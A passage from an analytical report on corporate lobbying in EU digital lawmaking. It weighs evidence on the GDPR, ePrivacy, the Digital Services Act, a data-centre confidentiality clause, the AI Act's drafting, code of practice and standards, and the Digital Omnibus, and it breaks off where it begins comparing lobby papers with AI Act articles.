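Campaign groups have less money than companies. In 2022 the 50 largest NGOs declared 40% less than the 50 largest companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech now edges out Big Energy in EU lobbying* (2022). This comparison would be hard to repeat today, because non-commercial organisations have not been able to declare a separate lobbying budget since September 2021. Meetings are easier to compare. NGOs make up 27% of the register but attended 16% of the Commission's meetings, and 84 of the 100 organisations with the most meetings represent corporate interests, according to Kergueno. Equal shares wouldn't necessarily be right, because officials need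 to talk to the companies whose products they regulate.

### Effort and effect

LobbyControl argues that steadily rising budgets show that companies see lobbying as an investment "that is paying off". Companies plausibly do see it that way, since they rarely keep paying for something they think is useless. But total spending doesn't show whether the lobbying works, and companies may well spend most when they are losing. The industry's declared budgets grew from €97 million to €113 million between 2021 and 2023, and in the middle of that period the EU adopted the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which the same companies had fought.

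Lobbying budgets measure only how much companies spend trying to influence a law. Measuring the effect of lobbying, like proving capture, requires comparing what a company asked for with what lawmakers adopted, and a handful of cases are documented well enough to try.

### Copied amendments and the GDPR

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. American technology companies and their associations objected to parts of it, including the definition of consent and the size of the fines, and sent MEPs papers containing draft amendments. The website LobbyPlag compared these papers with the amendments that MEPs then proposed. The Daily Dot reported an early count of 64 identical passages. The digital-rights network EDRi reported that the Parliament's internal market committee had adopted wording from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce in its official opinion.

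Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) names three British MEPs and gives the share of each one's amendments with lobby content: 25.45%, 23.64% and 22.73%. The first two figures would fit 14 and 13 amendments out of 55, so the two decimal places suggest more precision than such small counts support.

Copying shows where the words came from, but not whether the MEP already agreed with them. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, called the outcry "rather simplistic" and argued that the amount of lobbying should only be the starting point for analysis. Some defenders of the MEPs replied that campaign groups had got their own wording in too. Techdirt's *How Lobbyists' Changes To EU Data Protection Regulation Were Copied Word-For-Word* reported seeing no proof of this, and doubted that it would amount to balance anyway, given how much more money Amazon and eBay have.

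The internal market committee only advised on the GDPR, and a different committee led the negotiations. The final law of 2016 sets maximum fines of 4% of worldwide turnover, twice what the Commission had proposed. It keeps a right to have personal data erased, and still treats data as personal if names have been replaced with codes that could be linked back to them. Companies did gain a looser rule on consent, which must be "unambiguous" instead of "explicit" for most data. National governments had also wanted that change, so it isn't clear how much company lobbying contributed to it.

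### Google and the ePrivacy Regulation

In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the older directive. It would have extended the confidentiality rules for phone companies to messaging apps and required consent for most online tracking, which advertising companies depend on. It was also meant to reduce the number of cookie banners by letting people set their choices once, in the browser.

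In a memo dated 31 July 2019, Google wrote that it had "been successful in slowing down and delaying" the ePrivacy Regulation and had worked behind the scenes with other companies. It had prepared the memo for a meeting on 6 August with other large technology companies, including Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The public learned of the memo in October 2021, when a filing in an antitrust case that a group of US states had brought against Google was unredacted. Private Internet Access' *Google Allegedly Boasted of Slowing Down and Delaying ePrivacy Regulation* reproduces the passage. The states allege that the companies discussed how to forestall privacy protections in general, which is a broader claim than the quoted sentence supports.

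The proposed ePrivacy Regulation never became law. Parliament was ready to negotiate by October 2017, but the national governments took until February 2021 to agree on a position, and the talks that followed failed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. The old ePrivacy Directive, whose consent rules led to cookie banners, still applies.

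The memo is very good evidence of what Google wanted but poor evidence of what it achieved, because staff tend to overstate their own successes when writing to their managers. The proposal also remained pending for more than five years after 2019. The governments also disagreed among themselves, for example over how far telecoms companies should store communications data for the police. Proving that Google made the difference would require records showing that governments changed position after hearing from the companies. Without such records, it seems fair to conclude that the lobbying helped prolong a delay that might have happened anyway.

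### Google's 60-day plan

In autumn 2020 someone leaked a Google document about the Digital Services Act, which the Commission was about to propose. It set out a 60-day strategy to remove "unreasonable constraints" on the company's business and "reset the narrative", according to Silicon UK. One aim was to "increase pushback" on Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market. Reuters' *Google CEO apologises for document* adds that Google hoped to get American allies to help with this.

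Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, apologised to Breton in a video call. Pichai said he had not been shown the document or approved the plan, and that this was "not the way we operate", according to The Irish Times' *Google apologises to Thierry Breton over plan to target EU commissioner*. It is unclear from his statement how much of the plan his staff had already carried out.

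Lawmakers adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022 with its main duties in place. The largest platforms must assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits, and they face fines of up to 6% of turnover. Advertising was the most contested part. Several MEPs tried and failed to ban all ads based on tracking. The final law bans such ads only when they target minors or use sensitive data such as religion or health. Google and Meta therefore avoided a full ban, but the Commission's original proposal had contained neither of these narrower bans, so the law became stricter on this point during the negotiations.

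### Who speaks for small firms

Small firms attract more sympathy than Google. In the debate over tracking ads, MEPs heard from groups such as Targeting Startups and the Coalition for Digital Ads of SMEs, which argued that small businesses need cheap targeted advertising to find customers.

In October 2022 three social-democratic MEPs, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, filed complaints with the register against Google, Amazon, Meta and five associations. They alleged that the companies had hidden behind groups that they funded or instructed, and asked Parliament to withdraw the companies' access if the complaints proved right. *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints* (Lomas, 2022) goes through the documents and reports that the two coalitions weren't in the register, although some of their backers were. Several of those backers list the large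 technology companies as members.

Most of the accused denied the accusation. Google said it declares its partnerships in the register, including the one with the Connected Commerce Council, and Amazon said it doesn't work with that council in Europe. The council said the register's staff had looked into its entry earlier that year and closed the case without a sanction. The trade association CCIA had signed a few joint statements with Targeting Startups but denied ever paying it. Allied for Startups said its members, more than 40 start-up associations, vote on its priorities every year.

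Allied for Startups later had to correct its register entry after another complaint, because it had under-reported its lobbying budget for years, according to LobbyControl (2025). The under-reporting broke the rules, but it doesn't prove that Californian technology companies dictated the group's opinions. SME Connect, which ran the digital ads coalition, lists Meta, Google and Amazon among its members but claims to hold no coordinated positions on legislation, according to Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations*.

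The letter's argument may be sound whoever paid for it. A bakery that advertises to people within two kilometres would probably lose something under a complete ban. But when the funding is hidden, MEPs cannot tell whether the associations behind the letter are independent of each other. This also harms groups that really speak for small firms, because lawmakers start to doubt them all.

### A clause about data centres

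Lobbyists had much more success getting their wording copied into a less well-known set of EU rules, on reporting by data centres. A 2023 directive requires data centres to report figures such as their energy and water use, and the Commission had to write the detailed rules. Its draft of December 2023 provided for publishing the data in aggregated form. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE proposed the same new article in their comments, which would make all information on individual data centres confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reported that the final text of March 2024 contained this article almost word for word.

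The draft hadn't promised to publish figures for each site either. The new article mattered because it also stopped people from getting those figures through freedom-of-information requests. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article may breach EU transparency rules, including duties under an international treaty on access to environmental information.

The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter told the journalists that officials feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. The fear is reasonable, but only 36% of the data centres concerned have reported so far, even with the secrecy. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

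After the story came out in April 2026, 35 Green and Socialist MEPs asked the Commission to delete the clause, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission, which was revising the rules at the time, signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

### The companies' defence

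Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that companies defend lobbying as legal and necessary for lawmakers. They argue that it helps officials understand complex markets and judge the effects on innovation. Nine companies and associations, including Apple, TikTok and DIGITALEUROPE, rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's account of their lobbying on a planned consumer law when the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit, asked about it. Google and Meta didn't reply.

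They have a point. The Commission has no staff who run data centres, and someone who does may know that disclosing a particular figure would reveal a customer's traffic patterns to a competitor. Campaign groups also send in ready-made amendments, and nobody objects when an MEP adopts a good one. Asking for a change in the law is an ordinary part of democracy, even for very rich companies.

This defence fits some of the cases better than others. The papers sent to MEPs on the GDPR were expert advice from an interested party, and MEPs could see who had sent them. But slowing down a law behind the scenes or organising pushback against a commissioner does not inform anyone. On data centres, the law professor Kristina Irion suggested to Schmidt and Joyner that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. This would have kept the useful part of Microsoft's expertise without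 making everything secret.

### Why some laws survived

The GDPR and the Digital Services Act passed largely intact, while the ePrivacy Regulation never passed. Much of the difference probably comes from how the EU makes laws. To change a law, a company needs a majority in Parliament or among the governments, and its wording must then survive the final negotiations. Stopping a law is much easier, because a proposal fails if the governments never agree. A company that prefers the existing rules can therefore benefit from prolonging the disagreement, as with ePrivacy, where Google didn't need anyone to adopt its wording.

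The outcome of lobbying also depends on what governments already want. Many governments already had doubts about ePrivacy, so the companies had allies in the negotiations. By 2022 most governments wanted stricter rules for large platforms, and the companies couldn't find enough allies among them to block the Digital Services Act, despite a record lobbying budget.

Publicity may also have played a part. LobbyPlag exposed the copied amendments three years before lawmakers finished the GDPR, and Google's 60-day plan leaked before the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. In both cases, any MEP who backed the companies' wording knew that journalists were watching. The ePrivacy memo became public more than two years after Google wrote it, and the story of the data-centre clause came out two years after the clause became law. This pattern fits the idea that lobbying works best when few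 people are looking, but it comes from only four cases and could have another explanation. Journalists and activists look hardest at laws that already have strong public support, and those laws would be more likely to survive anyway.

There is no complete list of lobbying campaigns to check these against. They are known because someone leaked a file, sued a company or compared two texts, and campaigns that left no trace could have been more or less successful. LobbyControl wants a legally binding register with penalties for false figures. A duty to publish every amendment lobbyists propose while a law is still being negotiated would probably reveal more, because MEPs could see where a sentence came from before voting on it.

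## Industry influence on the AI Act, its code of practice and its standards

The AI Act's successive drafts are public, and journalists and campaign groups have obtained many of the papers that companies sent to officials during the drafting. For several disputes, researchers can therefore compare a company's request with the text before and after it, and ask who else wanted the same change.

### OpenAI's white paper

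In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. That September, the company sent officials at the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself but that people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME published the white paper after freedom-of-information requests, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

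The company objected to a proposed amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. It also wanted to be able to update a system for safety reasons without a new assessment. Finally, it wanted the high-risk list to exclude simple helper tasks, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check.

The position that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of EDRi told Perrigo. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same division of duties as OpenAI, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably changed more minds than the paper did. MEPs concluded that a list of uses didn't suit a model with thousands of uses, so they wrote separate duties for "foundation models", their name for general-purpose ones.

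OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. It avoided high-risk status but ended up with some duties, whereas the Commission had originally proposed none.

| Version | Systems on the high-risk list | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | All high-risk | No specific duties |
| Council, December 2022 | Exempt if the output is merely accessory to a decision | Some high-risk requirements, with the details left to the Commission |
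| Parliament, June 2023 | High-risk only if the risk is significant; a provider claiming otherwise must notify an authority, which can object | Separate duties, including risk assessment |
| Final law, 2024 | Provider judges for itself, documents its reasons and registers the system; profiling is always high-risk | Duties for all, and more for the largest models |

### Who decides what is high-risk

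Most companies don't build large models, so the exemption from the high-risk list matters more to them. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The Czech government, which was chairing the Council's talks, wrote an exemption into its drafts in the autumn of 2022. That fits the timing of OpenAI's paper, but many trade associations and governments also thought the list was too broad. They had a good argument, because a program that only puts CVs into a standard format hardly needs a conformity assessment.

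The exemption is easier to defend than the lack of an outside check on who uses it. Parliament's version gave the authority three months to object to a provider's claim. Negotiators dropped this check in autumn 2023, although Parliament's lawyers had warned that the draft left too much to providers' judgement. More than 100 civil society organisations had also asked lawmakers to remove the exemption. In December, Corporate Europe Observatory complained in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) that companies could now assess for themselves whether a system was high-risk.

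The removal of the check is hard to tie to any one company. National authorities would have had to answer a notification for every exempted system, which may have worried governments as much as the delay worried firms. The critics also got systems that profile people excluded from the exemption, and they won the register entry that DIGITALEUROPE tried to abolish in 2025.

### A threat and an open letter

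In testimony to the US Congress in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Later that month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

Altman's two positions are compatible, since someone can want licences for a few very powerful models and still think the European draft was badly written. A less flattering explanation from economic theory is that a licence would keep out competitors, while the European rules mostly added costs. His threat that OpenAI might leave is weak evidence about those costs, because leaving would have been expensive for the company and he could make the threat without following through.

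Until mid-2023, much of the lobbying over the Act happened out of public view, and *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) called it a "covert defanging" of the Act. On 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament adopted its position, more than 150 executives published an open letter. The signatories included executives from Renault, Siemens, Airbus and Heineken, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. They objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and asked for a law that stated broad principles and left the details to an expert body.

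Lawmakers didn't adopt that proposal. The final Act has well over 100 articles and imposes binding duties on model providers. But within five months, three governments had adopted the letter's central argument, that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

### November 2023

On 10 November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations, French, German and Italian officials refused to accept binding duties for foundation models, and Parliament's side ended the meeting early. The three governments then wrote a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which was based on a Reuters story.

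Under the "mandatory self-regulation" that France, Germany and Italy proposed for foundation models, developers would have had to follow a code and publish technical data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe. A European body would have written guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would have been no sanctions at first.

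Two start-ups had campaigned for this. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, argued that the Act was a product-safety law and should regulate applications. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, made a similar case in Berlin. It had just announced about $500 million in funding from investors that included SAP, Bosch and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl.

Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, later became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. He also helped to organise the June letter. In September 2023 the French government set up a committee on generative AI whose members included O, LeCun and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Mistral could therefore give the government its views through the committee, without having to request a meeting. O knew the subject, but he stood to make money if the government took his advice.

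The governments also had their own reasons. France wanted an AI industry that didn't depend on American suppliers, and parts of the German government disliked the idea of regulating a technology instead of its uses. The three governments could also point to the voluntary code for AI developers that the G7 countries had agreed at the end of October, whose principles their paper drew on. A government that already wanted a national champion would listen closely to the two firms that might fill that role. These motives make it difficult to say how much the lobbying added.

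### What the champions and Silicon Valley shared

Mistral demanded almost the same thing as its American competitors Google and Microsoft, which had argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts a model to a high-risk use. This would benefit all makers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, and move the costs to the firms that build products on those models. Most of these firms are smaller, and many are European. In 2025, BDI warned against this shift.

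Mistral also had American investors. The Californian firm Lightspeed led the company's first funding round in June 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz led the second, of €385 million, which Mistral announced in December.

The compromise of 8 December 2023 put binding duties on providers of all general-purpose models and further duties on providers of those with systemic risk. It also took up the idea of a code of practice, which would spell out the duties, but the Commission could fine providers for breaching the law itself.

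This outcome favoured the European champions over some of their Silicon Valley competitors. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 was among the few models then above the threshold for systemic risk, and no model from Mistral or Aleph Alpha was. Lawmakers also exempted open-source models below the systemic-risk tier from most documentation duties. This helped Mistral and Meta, which published models that anyone could download, but not OpenAI and Google, which kept theirs closed.

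Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) concluded in November that the big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements for foundation models out of the Act. Within weeks, the compromise included such requirements. The lobbying may still have made them lighter, since Parliament had wanted every provider to assess risks and the final text requires this only of the largest.

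President Macron criticised the deal, and France held back its support until the governments approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. On 26 February, Microsoft and Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and invest €15 million. Several MEPs were furious because French officials had spent months arguing that strict rules would destroy Europe's alternative to the American companies.

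The deal is poor evidence that Microsoft was behind Mistral's campaign, although the timing looks bad. A start-up that sells models needs a cloud company to distribute them, and €15 million is less than a twentieth of what Mistral had raised in December. The American venture investors are a better example of overlapping interests, because they already had a stake during the dispute. But that stake doesn't show that anyone in California told Mistral what to say, since Mistral would have gained from lighter rules even if its investors had been French.

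### Writing the code of practice

Leaving a law's details for later gives companies another chance to influence them, as Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, who began drafting the code for general-purpose models in September 2024. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions, workshops and written feedback.

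Model providers also met the chairs in dedicated workshops without the other participants, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). In April 2025 the group and its partner LobbyControl concluded, from interviews with insiders and from lobbying papers, that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting, Euronews reported. In June they took a complaint about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the draft in the final weeks. The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

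Separate workshops for developers make some sense because only they know how they test their models and what an extra test costs, and they may speak more freely without their critics in the room. But nobody else in the meeting can correct them. Publishing a summary of each workshop would have let outsiders do so while keeping most of the benefit.

The clearest change between the drafts concerns the dangers that providers of the largest models must always assess. The second draft, from December 2024, listed five:

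- cyber-attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- large-scale manipulation;
- loss of control over the model;
- large-scale discrimination.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called a draft of the code of practice "regulatory overreach". In the third draft, which followed in March, the experts moved discrimination to a second list of risks that providers only had to consider.

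Meta objected before the change, but the experts had a legal reason for making it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, whereas small models can also discriminate. Rights groups answered that a biased model does more damage when millions of people use it than when hundreds do. The final code of July 2025 partly reversed the change. It keeps four risks that providers must assess and requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

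Companies didn't get everything they wanted. The final code still expects outside evaluators to test the largest models, unless the provider can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or can't find a qualified evaluator. One of the code's five copyright measures requires providers to respect the wishes of rights holders who don't want their websites used for training, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Publishers and artists' associations found the copyright chapter too weak, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found it too strict.

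### Who signed, and why Meta didn't

A day after the Commission published the code, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still studying it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI and Google then signed. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral and Aleph Alpha are also on the list, less than two years after they had fought binding rules. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

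Meta refused to sign the code of practice on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also cited the European companies that had asked for a pause earlier that month, and predicted that the code would hold back firms that build on advanced models.

Kaplan's claim that the code exceeds the Act has some basis. The Act requires providers of the largest models to test them, but its preamble allows either internal or external testing, while the code normally expects both. The code is voluntary, so companies that think it goes too far can decline to sign it, as Meta did, though they must still meet the Act's own duties. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing reason to refuse, because a company that doesn't sign gives up the clearest way to show compliance. Meta may have accepted that disadvantage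 because it objected to the copyright chapter, or because it hoped lawmakers would drop the model rules, as it asked them to do three months later.

The signatories' reasons were partly self-interested too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities, and signing the safety chapter commits a company to something similar. They were therefore already doing much of what the chapter requires, while a competitor without such a framework would have to build one. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had described this motive in early 2024.

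The code has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers, because the Act requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. This regular contact with their regulator may help settle practical questions, but it could also give signatories an opportunity to weaken the code's commitments. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules and list of members.

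In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into possible mismatches between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, including on energy-use reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). She also asked how the Commission had decided whether to give the code general validity, which would make it apply to companies that hadn't signed, such as Meta.

### How a technical choice becomes a legal one

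Standards for high-risk systems get less attention than the code, but they will affect many more firms. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in 2021 to write them. A standard reaches its legal effect in several steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request that sets out what the standards must cover.
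2. Experts whom the national bodies have appointed write a draft and try to reach consensus.
3. Anyone in a member country can comment on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

After the last step, a firm that follows the standard enjoys the presumption of conformity. If the standard on bias told providers of recruitment software to compare results for men and women but set no limit on the difference, a provider could find a large gap, record it and still have followed the standard. To challenge the provider, an authority would have to explain why following the standard wasn't enough. The committee's choice of test method would in effect have been a decision about discrimination. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time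 participant in the standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" and still cause harm.

### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish its members' employers, and its code of conduct limits what participants may say about each other. So Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and found 143 people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

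The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants sell advice, so they have more reason than officials to mention the committee online, which could inflate their share of the list. The count also gives only limited support to the claim that "Big Tech" dominates. More than half of the company representatives were European. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American companies, and civil society had as many representatives.

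The European Commission gave the Ombudswoman a different account in February 2026. In a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A self-employed consultant could count as independent in this survey and as industry in the other, which may explain part of the gap. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. The year before, the European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still provided most participants.

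Even Commission officials can't settle the question from the committee's records. They can log in to its platform, but the member list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Headcount also matters less than activity and votes. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national bodies of several countries and so have employees in several delegations. One expert saw people from seven countries support similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees have regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the position its national committee agreed.

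Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations have a right to take part in standard-setting but can't vote. The Commission gives the four official organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. That is less than half of what Meta declares for lobbying in Brussels. The organisations still have some influence, because the small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the one on inclusiveness.

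### One lost battle and a long delay

The best-documented dispute on the European committee concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. According to an expert who took part, large American companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also the committee's editor for this item. Adopting the standard would have been convenient for companies that already followed it elsewhere.

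In the international standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An organisation assessing its own risks can weigh a danger to job applicants against the profit from the product. The Commission therefore judged the standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line and wrote a separate one.

That separate standard, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI when the Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The companies therefore lost the dispute over the content, but it had delayed the start of the work on quality management by more than a year, which benefited any company that wanted a later deadline.

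Some people whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were delaying on purpose. That is possible, but there are enough other explanations for the late standards:

- The Commission sent its first request in 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, and replaced it in 2025.
- When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, with how the standards fitted together and with their scope.
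- Standards committees had until then mostly dealt with the safety of products. Nobody had written a harmonised standard on fundamental rights before.
- Consensus takes time. By the end of 2025 the committee had adopted a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The committee keeps its minutes confidential, which makes it harder to tell obstruction from ordinary disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman about this in July 2025. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until it publishes a reference to the finished standard, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected using the rules it applies to its own expert groups, which bar members with a conflict of interest and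 so would exclude every company that makes AI.

That is a good reason to let companies take part, but a weak reason to leave out their names. An engineer listed as a Microsoft employee can contribute the same expertise, and her colleagues could then see when seven delegations share an employer. In April 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, told the Commission that important questions about transparency remained open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the content of standards before approving them, and suggested that it use its influence to make the standards bodies more open.

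### What rights groups won

The final Act includes protections that civil society groups campaigned for, as well as changes that companies requested. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't ban emotion recognition at work and in schools, or the scraping of faces from the internet. It also didn't require any deployer to assess the effect on fundamental rights, or give rejected applicants a right to an explanation. Parliament added versions of these protections to its position, and they stayed in the final text, often in a narrower form. For instance, Parliament wanted most deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on rights, but the final text requires this of far fewer.

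The same caution applies to these successes as to OpenAI's. Many MEPs wanted a ban on emotion recognition before anyone lobbied them, so a campaign group that takes credit for it may be exaggerating, as Google's staff may have done in their memo on the ePrivacy Regulation.

Rights groups also lost on live facial recognition in public places. They wanted a complete ban, and Parliament voted for one in June 2023, but the final Act allows the police to use the technology for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Although some companies sell the technology, the strongest demand for the exceptions came from national governments, which wanted to use it in their own police forces.

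## The Digital Omnibus compared with industry demands

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a pause in the AI Act, after ruling one out in July. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the change to the technology companies and the Trump administration. Their claim is easier to test than most claims about lobbying because the demands, the Commission's proposal and, for the AI part, the final law are all public.

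### From "no stop the clock" to a proposal

On 4 July 2025, the day after the chief executives' letter, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. A month earlier, though, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had told national ministers that she wouldn't rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready.

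Several governments also wanted a delay. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing in June 2025 and asked for a pause, and the Czech and Polish governments were open to one. In September Mario Draghi proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. On 18 November, at a summit in Berlin, France and Germany asked for a 12-month postponement.

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus the next day. One of its two proposals would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and several other data laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029. Virkkunen wanted to "get rid of regulatory clutter".

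The Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems begin six months after it had confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, or 12 months after for AI in products. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### Pressure from Washington

The American government had objected to European AI rules throughout 2025. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit in February. In August the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Days later President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

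The *Financial Times* reported on 7 November, citing a senior EU official, that the Commission was discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. On 24 November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. The Commission had already published its proposal, so his remark could have influenced only later changes to it.

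American pressure probably made the Commission keener to show that it was loosening rules, but it explains the content of the package less well. The US government complained most about digital taxes, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and the omnibus left the main duties in both laws unchanged. The delay to rules on recruitment software and X-ray machines was closer to what the French and German governments had asked for.

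### How Parliament and the governments settled the AI part

According to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus*, almost all the parliamentary groups criticised the Digital Omnibus when Commission officials came to defend it in January 2026. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that MEPs at the same hearing questioned whether American technology companies had influenced the proposals.

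The AI part nevertheless moved quickly, because without a new law the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started on 2 August. Parliament and the governments both settled their positions in March and preferred fixed dates to the Commission's flexible start, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026).

Parliament and the governments disagreed mainly about AI in products that sector laws already cover. Parliament wanted lighter duties for it, and the governments were more cautious. Talks broke down in late April after twelve hours. "It was not possible to reach an agreement," a Cypriot official said on behalf of the governments, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens blamed the centre-right European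 People's Party (EPP), the German chancellor Friedrich Merz and Virkkunen. They said Virkkunen had proposed the adjournment herself instead of acting as an honest broker.

The Greens also complained that the breakdown of the talks endangered the delay. By then even the Commission's critics in the negotiations were counting on a postponement, so it is hard to argue that only technology companies wanted it. Negotiators reached a deal two weeks later, and the governments' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026).

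### Articles beside lobby papers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) appeared in January, while Parliament was still working on its position. For each change, it prints the Commission's proposed wording, followed by quotes from companies and associations that had asked for something similar. Many of the quotes come from responses to the Commission's public consultation, and others come from the German lobby register or documents the two groups obtained.

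Three of its comparisons concern the AI Act.

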